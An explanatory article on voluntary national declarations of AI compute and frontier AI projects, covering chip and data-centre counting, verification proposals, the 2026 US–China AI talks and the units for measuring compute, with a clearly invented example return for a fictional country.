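# Voluntary declarations of national AI compute and frontier AI projects

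## What is a voluntary national declaration of AI compute and projects?

A voluntary national declaration of AI compute and projects is a statement in which a government tells other governments, or the public, how much AI computing capacity its country has, which advanced AI projects it backs and how those projects manage their risks. No treaty requires the declaration, and no inspectors check it. "Compute" means the capacity to train and run AI systems, which can be measured in chips, operations per second or electrical power. The projects are mainly frontier AI projects, which aim to build systems at or near the most capable level of the day. The idea comes from arms control, where states have exchanged figures on troops, weapons and laboratories for decades.

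### Chips, clusters and data centres

The physical unit of AI compute is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the large volume of parallel arithmetic that AI systems need. The best-known families are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven that is always on, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 in 2022.

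Operators pack these chips into racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 chips. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A cluster is thousands of chips wired together to work on one job. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips, and its boundary is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they run AI hardware, are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 kilometres) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings don't have to share a network, so one data centre may contain several clusters.

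Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The world's AI data centres could by then draw some tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. In November 2026 the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* was the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A data centre that counts as large in another country may be much smaller. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

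### Why count compute at all?

A country's AI software, data and researchers are hard to count, which makes them poor subjects for a declaration of its AI strength. Software and data are very easy to copy, and engineers take their skills with them when they move abroad. Finished models are little better, because even their developers cannot reliably determine what happens inside them.

Compute is different for several reasons, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Frontier AI requires it, others can detect it because it takes up space and power, its quantity is measurable, sellers can withhold it, and few companies make or own much of it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration is useful for declarations because most countries import their chips, and the sellers also keep records.

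A chip count measures a country's computing capacity, but not what the country has done with it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that Google and Meta use significant amounts of AI compute to recommend content and advertisements. A country with 100,000 chips might likewise be using them to recommend advertisements, or it might be training a frontier model. The case for including projects in a declaration is that hardware figures alone would not show which.

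### Four choices that define a declaration

A declaration may be *voluntary or required*. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to exchange information about major military activities voluntarily; a treaty can instead require states to report. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that states have met stern political reactions when they abruptly abandoned long-standing reporting practices that no law required.

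A declaration may be *public or confidential*. Publication lets researchers, journalists and legislators compare the figures with their own. A confidential exchange reaches fewer readers, but states may disclose more detail in it. They have some reason to want confidentiality for AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

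A declaration may cover *holdings or transfers*. Holdings are what a state has at a given date, and transfers are what crosses its borders in a period. Transfers are easier to compare because the exporter and importer each record the same shipment. However, they leave out what a country makes for itself and do not show what has broken down or gone out of use. To estimate national shares, Epoch AI had to combine customs records with data on domestic production. Its *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. On those figures, honest declarations from those two governments would cover about four-fifths of the total.

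Lastly, a declaration may be *checked or unchecked*. Checking it means testing the state's statement against evidence that the state does not control. Puscas describes how European practice moved from voluntary exchanges in 1975 to verifiable measures in the Stockholm Document of 1986, and then to annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections in the Vienna Document of 1990.

The declaration discussed here is voluntary and unverified. A state could publish it or share it only with other governments, and could count stocks or shipments of chips. It could also choose differently for different parts of the same document. For example, it might publish a national total but tell only other governments which towns the chips are in.

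### What would be in it?

A declaration would cover chip stocks, large data centres, government-backed projects and safety practices. The closest existing model is probably the set of forms that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention, which also cover sites, programmes and rules. According to Puscas, governments use these forms to report research centres and laboratories, national biological defence programmes, vaccine production facilities, past offensive or defensive programmes, and relevant legislation.

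The return below is an illustration. The country and all its figures are invented.

| Heading | Republic of Varland: position on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Circulation | Parts 1 and 4 public; parts 2 and 3 for participating governments only |
| 1. Chip stock | 200,000 AI chips installed on national territory, with the stated performance of about 260,000 Nvidia H100s. Owners: the state 8,000; domestic companies 52,000; foreign companies 140,000. A further 20,000 chips delivered but not yet installed |
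| 2. Large data centres (over 50 megawatts) | Northport, 190 megawatts; Elm Valley, 110; Castra, 70. Together they house 185,000 of the installed chips |
| 3. Government-backed projects | A national language model for public services, under the Ministry of Science, on 12,000 rented chips. One defence project, without details |
| 4. Safety practices | A national institute tests state-funded models for dangerous capabilities before release. Developers report serious incidents to the same institute, which also answers queries from other governments |
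| Outside this return | Chips that Varland's companies own or rent abroad; all holdings of the intelligence services |

Even a page this short can be roughly checked for consistency. The three large sites hold 185,000 chips, which at about 1,000 watts each would draw 185 megawatts. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. That gives 370 megawatts, which matches the declared total for the three sites. This check would catch careless errors but not deliberate deception by a determined government, since Varland supplies both numbers.

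The statement of what the declaration excludes may matter more than any of the figures, because Varland could move its most sensitive work to the intelligence services, or to rented chips in another country, without making a false entry.

The reference date also matters because a return can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Varland's stock grew at that pace, a return read six months after its reference date would understate the stock by more than a third. Military inventories seldom change so fast, so an annual cycle that works for tanks may be too slow for chips.

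### What is the declaration meant to achieve?

Diplomats would class such a declaration as a confidence-building measure, which is meant to reduce states' uncertainty about one another's capabilities and intentions without limiting arms. The reasoning is that a government that does not know what a rival has will tend to prepare for the worst case, and its preparations will then alarm the rival. More accurate information can slow this cycle, but only if governments have been overestimating their rivals. A state that learns its rival is further ahead than it had thought may well speed up its own preparations.

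Among these measures, Puscas separates transparency and cooperation measures from constraint measures, under which states accept some limit on what they do. The 1999 Vienna Document, for instance, restricts how often a state may hold military activities with more than 40,000 troops. Varland's return is a transparency measure, so the country could double its chips next year and remain in good standing by reporting the new total.

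A voluntary declaration also differs from the baseline declaration in an inspected treaty, although the two documents might look identical. Under an inspected treaty, inspectors use the declaration as their starting point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how states might enforce AI agreements, describes a process that brings most existing chips under control through declarations each state must make on entry. The other parties then search for undeclared capacity, and any they find is either monitored or dismantled by its owner. Meanwhile, monitors track new chips from the factory into supervised sites so that the original count stays complete.

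Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly divide the checker's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm that declared uses of large-scale compute are what the state claims, and the second is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires both a full account of the known data centres and some assurance that no hidden ones exist. A voluntary declaration supplies the claims but completes neither task. Leaving out a data centre would violate an inspected treaty and carry whatever penalties the parties had agreed, but it is not a violation in Varland's case because Varland did not have to make a declaration.

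A voluntary declaration is "unchecked" in the sense that it lacks an agreed check with results that both sides accept. States would still compare any declaration with what they learn through national technical means, their own remote ways of checking one another, such as satellites and signals interception. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work among six possible layers of verification and note that one state can carry it out alone. They also call it more adversarial than the alternatives, hard for third parties to confirm and of unclear effectiveness, and they treat satellite images as a supplement.

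The UN Scientific Advisory Board states in a brief that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It nonetheless lists self-reporting among the simpler techniques that an incremental approach would have to begin with, because sophisticated checks inside the chips would take some years to develop and install widely.

### Whose compute is it?

AI compute is usually harder for a government to count than its own tanks, because most of it belongs to large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The owner is often not the user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the compute on which OpenAI and Anthropic run. A machine's location doesn't establish who uses it either, since many of the machines in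 the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) serve remote customers through the cloud. Chips in Varland could belong to an American company, train a model for a developer in a third country, and still appear in Varland's declaration because they are housed there.

Before a state can declare its AI compute and projects, it has to find out what is in its territory. Public sources would give it only part of that information. Epoch AI's database of data centres, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covered an estimated 45 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 78 per cent. The government would have to ask companies for the rest and would probably need a law to make them answer, so a state's voluntary declaration may depend on compulsory reporting at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement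 under discussion, in which developers notify their host government before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the compute confirm the notice before they grant access.

Some owners of AI chips will not want anyone, including their government, to know about them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. If Chinese officials compiled a declaration from company reports, firms with smuggled chips would have good reason not to report them. The declaration could then miss a large share of the country's compute, even if the officials did not intend to mislead.

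## Who has proposed that states exchange such data, and what have governments agreed?

Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed that states report their AI chips to one another or to an international body. In most of these proposals, reporting is the first step of a treaty with inspectors. The best-known list of voluntary measures covers accidents and safety tests but not chips. The United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI compute, agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents. The published results of those talks do not commit either side to share figures on chips or data centres.

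### Declarations that inspectors would check

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes an early scheme in which states would report their most advanced AI chips, and where they keep them, to an international body. Checks would then look for chips being moved to undeclared locations, chips already running there, and tampering with the design of chips at known locations. Baker calls the scheme hypothetical and "not a policy suggestion", and uses it to show that the checking could be done without burdening states more than they have accepted before.

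Nuclear safeguards are the model for such data exchanges. Under the nonproliferation treaties, a state declares the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory. International inspectors measure the material, check each site's layout against the declaration and keep the site under surveillance. They find undeclared sites partly by investigating tips from national intelligence agencies.

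The history of nuclear verification gives mixed support to chip declarations. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. A voluntary chip declaration would be weaker than that earlier system because nobody would inspect even the declared sites.

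Baker also found that all the strongest systems had weaker predecessors. Nuclear inspectors at first covered only research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker therefore recommends an initial, incomplete system for AI. This is probably the best historical argument for starting modestly, but it only partly supports a voluntary declaration. Baker wants the initial system to include powers that states can extend quickly once they have the political will, whereas a voluntary declaration sets a precedent but creates no such powers.

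Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so under treaties, in exchange for the same kind of information. Baker also thought states were less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear technology, because in 2023 they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

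Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an international registry of AI chips with audits. The main difference from Baker's scheme is that the companies that make, sell and resell the chips would record each transfer, so the registry would not depend on any government's own statements. It would also help a government that wanted to make a declaration but did not know which chips were on its territory.

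In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a more demanding plan, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. To make the limit enforceable, it requires members to bring large groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where monitors can watch them, and to give advance notice of chip transfers. The process that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, with compulsory declarations on entry and a search for undeclared chips, also uses declarations to help enforce a rule.

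At the United Nations, the Scientific Advisory Board's brief comes closest to the subject. The board advises the Secretary-General and does not speak for member states, so the brief is not evidence that governments want an exchange. It describes an arrangement in which developers notify only their host government of large training runs. Other states would learn of these runs only if the host government passed the information on, which a national declaration would do. The board treats self-reporting as an early stage on the way to outside oversight, so its brief belongs more with the inspected schemes than with the voluntary ones.

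### Voluntary exchanges that leave out the chips

The most direct attempt to list voluntary measures for advanced AI took place in 2023, when OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list what the participants came up with:

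- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents that describe a model and its risks
- records of where content comes from, and watermarks
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

AI companies or governments could carry these out, but none is a declaration of chips or data centres. The proceedings mention reports on weapon transfers and exchanges of data on troop movements as historical examples, so the participants knew of the precedent.

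The proceedings also contain a likely explanation for the omission. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security arrangements that require too much transparency about national capabilities. Governments and companies can share safety research and withhold capability research, because the two are largely separate. A chip count, however, mainly measures capability, and a rival learns little about safety from it.

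The proceedings make a good general case for voluntary measures. These need fewer negotiators than a treaty, attract states that would not risk their credibility on a formal commitment, and can start small and grow into binding rules. States can also change or discard them easily, which is useful when the technology changes quickly but a problem for a rival that wants a steady series of figures. The proceedings add that rule-making under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concentrated on weapons that the forum had identified, and so excluded many uses of AI. That approach would not easily cover a national stock of chips, most of which are in commercial data centres.

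| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker (hypothetical) | States | Advanced AI chips and their locations | An international body | Inspectors |
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Chip transfers | An international registry | Auditors |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | AI developers | Plans to train a highly capable model | The host government | The companies that supply the compute |
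| Scher and colleagues | Treaty members | Facilities with large groups of chips; chip transfers, in advance | The treaty's own body | Monitors |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Treaty members | Chips they hold on entry | The other members | The other members and monitors |
| Shoker and colleagues | AI companies or governments | Incidents, model documents, datasets and evaluations | One another or the public | No binding check |

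Nothing in the table matches Varland's return, in which a government voluntarily reports its chips to other governments and nobody inspects them. Those who propose reporting chip figures want them for enforcement, so they add inspectors or auditors. The workshop participants chose subjects that reveal less because they were looking for something states might accept without enforcement.

### The US–China talks of 2026

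The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That November, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But they held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

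The United States and China resumed contact in May 2026. Anthropic had just introduced Mythos, a model that could hack into government databases and banks, and it alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times. When President Trump visited President Xi in Beijing, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, Quartz reported. The two governments can work on that problem without knowing how many chips the other has.

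On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The known American proposals were narrower than that phrase, which could also cover an exchange of compute figures. Besides the alerts, Washington had floated the idea that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI, according to a person briefed on the discussions who is cited in Chen (2026), *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*.

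Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, with the next session in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official texts side by side. They are almost the same, though the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses AI. Neither passage mentions data on chips, data centres or projects.

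The incident channel is the kind of confidence-building measure that the 2023 workshop listed first. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought both countries could easily set it up but doubted they would use it effectively. His doubt has some basis, because US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

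The US and Chinese governments kept chip controls largely apart from the AI talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the Beijing visit in May that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Reuters' *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. In September he said Washington had taken all national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. China did not mention them in its own list of eight results from the summit either, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The controls stayed largely in force.

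Excluding US export controls made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but it is an obstacle to a later compute declaration. Chinese officials could hardly discuss a figure for China's installed chips without discussing the controls, because the figure would help US officials judge how well they work.

### November: testing practices and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said that as a next step the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Varland's return, this would come under part 4, on safety practices. The exchange he described would cover nothing in the parts on chips, sites or projects. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, was more cautious the same day, telling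 reporters that technical-level conversations had taken place and that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

The September agreement was also slow to take effect. VOA (2026) reported that in mid-November the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and the governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The people who described this did not say what caused the delay, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*.

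Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

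The leaders had been general in other respects too. Trump called safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" a positive thing, and when a reporter asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Unlike an oral understanding, a declaration of compute requires definitions, because each government has to know which chips to count before it can report a number.

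A fourth meeting of the year may follow at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Rubio expected AI to come up. The G20 has already dealt with AI once in 2026, at an innovation summit in North Carolina around the start of September. Chen reported that China signed the American-backed Carolina Principles there, which discourage governments from making rules specifically for AI. That result does not favour reporting duties.

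### Has any government offered to exchange compute data?

The United States and China, whose figures would matter most, have not announced any plan to exchange data on chips, data centres or frontier AI projects. Official summaries and press accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no such offer by either government, though either could have made one in private, and a third country could have made one elsewhere.

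Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States sought closer cooperation on the AI supply chain by signing the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration sets out joint policy and does not report what each country holds. According to VOA, the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and protect the ports, energy supplies and networks on which the industry depends. Partners that cooperate against smuggling would have a use for one another's shipment records, so a group like this might find it easier to exchange transfer data than the United States and China would. China is outside the group, and its foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field.

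### Why Washington and Beijing are cautious

Neither government has publicly explained why it withholds compute figures from the other, and it is unclear whether either has asked for them. Their reasons can only be inferred from what they say about AI agreements in general.

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A voluntary declaration would not regulate AI, so this objection does not strictly apply, but an administration that dislikes international rules may also dislike a first step towards them. Competition is a more serious obstacle. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce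 Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting.

American officials also distrust Chinese companies. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reported. US officials who believe the accusation would not readily accept a Chinese chip count without verification.

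Beijing professes concern about AI safety but opposes steps that might keep Chinese developers behind their American rivals, according to The Straits Times. Shortly before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. This is an opponent's interpretation of Chinese motives, but it fits what happened in Switzerland.

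Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that Beijing has grown more confident that China can supply its own chips. The market research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Greater confidence could make Chinese officials more willing to publish a figure for national compute, particularly a flattering one. That figure would also become more useful to other governments as foreign companies' sales records cover less of China's stock each year.

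Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. If he is right, the schemes with inspections proposed by Baker and by Scher and colleagues will have to wait, leaving only voluntary measures. So far the two governments have chosen voluntary measures that require them to disclose the least about their own strength.

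## How would a state count its compute?

A state can report the same stock of AI chips in at least six units, and the choice of unit can change which of two states appears to have more compute. The total also depends on which chips, sites and owners the declaration covers. Most of the figures would come from companies, which keep the number of chips at each site secret unless a law requires them to report it.

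### Six units

The simplest measure is the *number of chips*. It needs no technical data, but it counts a chip from 2017 the same as a chip from 2026.

*FLOP/s*, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do each second, measures that difference. The figure is only useful alongside the numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Nvidia doubles both speeds in its headline figures by assuming that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. These are all peak speeds, and real workloads run slower, often at half the peak or less.

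US export controls adjust for precision with a measure called *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, without sparsity. Each operation is a multiplication and an addition, so the formula counts it twice. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 does 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits it does about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP hardly changes.

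*H100-equivalents* measure the computing power of other chips as a number of H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. The unit is easier to picture than TPP and harder to confuse with other units. For example, 15,824 is both the TPP of one H100 and the number of 16-bit operations, in trillions, that sixteen H100s do each second, so an official who wrote "15,824" without a unit could mislead the reader by a factor of 16.

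*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors. It often limits how fast a trained language model can produce text, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters for AI but consider operations per second more important overall. Their draft is mainly about training, however, and a government that wanted to know how many users a rival could serve might give memory more weight.

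*Megawatts* measure how much power the chips or their buildings can draw. Power companies and building permits already record such figures, so a government can collect them without knowing which chips are inside. It has to say whether a figure covers the chips alone or the whole data centre, which draws about twice as much power.

### One stock, several honest totals

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s and 300,000 H20s. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after October 2023, when the United States restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H20 is slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has faster memory. It is widely reported to perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a power draw of 400 watts. The corresponding figures for the most powerful version of the H100 are 989 trillion operations a second, 3.35 terabytes a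 second and 700 watts.

| Unit | 100,000 H100s | 300,000 H20s | Total | H100s' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 25% |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 98.9 × 10^18 | 44.4 × 10^18 | 143.3 × 10^18 | 69% |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 197.9 × 10^18 | 88.8 × 10^18 | 286.7 × 10^18 | 69% |
| TPP | 1.58 billion | 0.71 billion | 2.29 billion | 69% |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 44,900 | 144,900 | 69% |
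| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 335,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,535,000 | 22% |
| Power of the chips alone (megawatts) | 70 | 120 | 190 | 37% |

Each H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 under the usual conversion. If the state converted by memory bandwidth instead, each would count as about 1.2 H100s, and the total would be roughly 458,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the figure in the table.

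A neighbour with 145,000 H100s and nothing else would match the state in H100-equivalents, but it would have little more than a third as many chips, about half the power draw, and just under a third of the memory bandwidth. All four comparisons are correct. The neighbour could train a large model about as fast, at least on paper, while the state with the H20s could probably run finished models for many more users. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) points out that people often speak of compute as if all of it were interchangeable, but a chip that excels at one task may do much worse at another.

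A state could more easily inflate its total through its choice of precision. Reporting 8-bit instead of 16-bit FLOP/s doubles the figure for the same chips, and quoting speeds with sparsity would roughly double it again.

A state would probably do best to declare how many chips of each model it has, because readers can then work out any other unit, though this reveals more than a single total would. For chips that a country designs at home and doesn't sell abroad, the declaration would also have to state each model's speed, memory and power, and other governments might have no chip on which to test those claims.

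### Which chips, and how small a site?

No sharp line separates AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues include general hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI, and use a cluster's total speed to decide what matters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors. The two counts could differ greatly in a country with millions of gaming computers, although few of those are connected in a way that would help train a frontier model.

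A declaration also needs a minimum size, or officials would have to count the chips in every university laboratory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a very low one. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any group of chips, in one place or joined by fast links, with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. It takes 107 H20s to exceed the limit on speed but only 14 to exceed it on memory, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and each H100 has 80.

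A threshold of 10 megawatts is far higher, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who use it as the size below which satellites may fail to recognise a data centre. They cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. A declaration that began at 10 megawatts would therefore leave out the great majority of data centres. These figures include data centres of every kind, however, and the smaller ones may hold only a modest share of the world's AI chips, since operators put most of their newest chips in very large buildings.

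A state could still hide much of its compute below such a threshold. Suppose the state in the example spread its 300,000 H20s over 60 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 4 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so none would reach the threshold. Every entry in the declaration would be true, but it would omit three-quarters of the country's chips, 31 per cent of its 16-bit speed and 78 per cent of its memory bandwidth.

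The importance of small sites depends on whether developers can train one model across many of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips might share a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch relatively small data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), reach the same conclusion, but it depends on their deliberately pessimistic assumption that such training loses little efficiency. Baker and colleagues focus on larger activities, those that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that their rules don't intrude on smaller work.

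Other proposals fall between the two lines. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Miotti and colleagues that would regulate clusters from 10^17 FLOP/s and one by Aguirre that would do so from 10^18. These thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 H100 chips at 16-bit speed. A sensible compromise for a voluntary declaration would be to list only the large sites individually but include the small ones in the national total. Officials could estimate the small sites' share from sales records if they had no figures from the sites.

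### Chips in storage, chips abroad and chips in uniform

A state would have to decide how to count chips that are not installed, since chips in a warehouse could be running within months. Scher and colleagues treat surplus, broken and retired chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. That rule is strict, but a voluntary declaration has no inspectors, and a state could otherwise leave out working chips by calling them broken. Listing installed, stored and retired chips separately would solve most of the problem. A declaration in megawatts can't do this, because stored chips draw no power.

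A state could count the chips on its soil or the chips under its control. Counting by location is more practical because each chip is in only one country at a time. If every state used this rule, the world total would include each chip once. If Varland, the invented country whose return appeared earlier, declared the chips on its territory and the United States declared all chips that American companies own, both would count the American-owned chips in Varland.

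But counting compute by territory can mislead about who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to late 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, which the study uses as a rough stand-in for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value, probably an underestimate because information on China is scarce. The study could not identify the operators of more than half of the projects.

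Control matters because governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A state could therefore declare the chips on its soil and list separately those that its companies own or rent in other countries. The separate figure should not count toward the world total. Rented chips are harder to count because a customer may rent 10,000 for one week and none the next, so an average over the year would be more informative than the number on a single day.

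*State-owned or private.* In Varland's return the state owned 8,000 of the 200,000 installed chips, so a government that declared only its own would have reported 4 per cent of the total. An early plan by a task force of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had this weakness. *Computation as a national resource*, a newsletter article, reports that the task force intended to survey government agencies and national AI clouds, but not commercial services, military computing or "edge" devices, such as phones and cameras that run AI themselves.

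States are unlikely to publish the location of military and intelligence computers. They could include the chips in the national total without saying where they are, or exclude them and say so, as Varland does for its intelligence services. Including them is better for the reader, but it requires intelligence agencies to give a number to whoever compiles the return.

All participants need the same reference date, or chips in transit between countries may be counted twice or not at all. Scher and colleagues propose that states submit a first register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a register updated every 90 days would understate Varland's compute by about 20 per cent just before each update, compared with 60 per cent for an annual return.

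### What public counts have found

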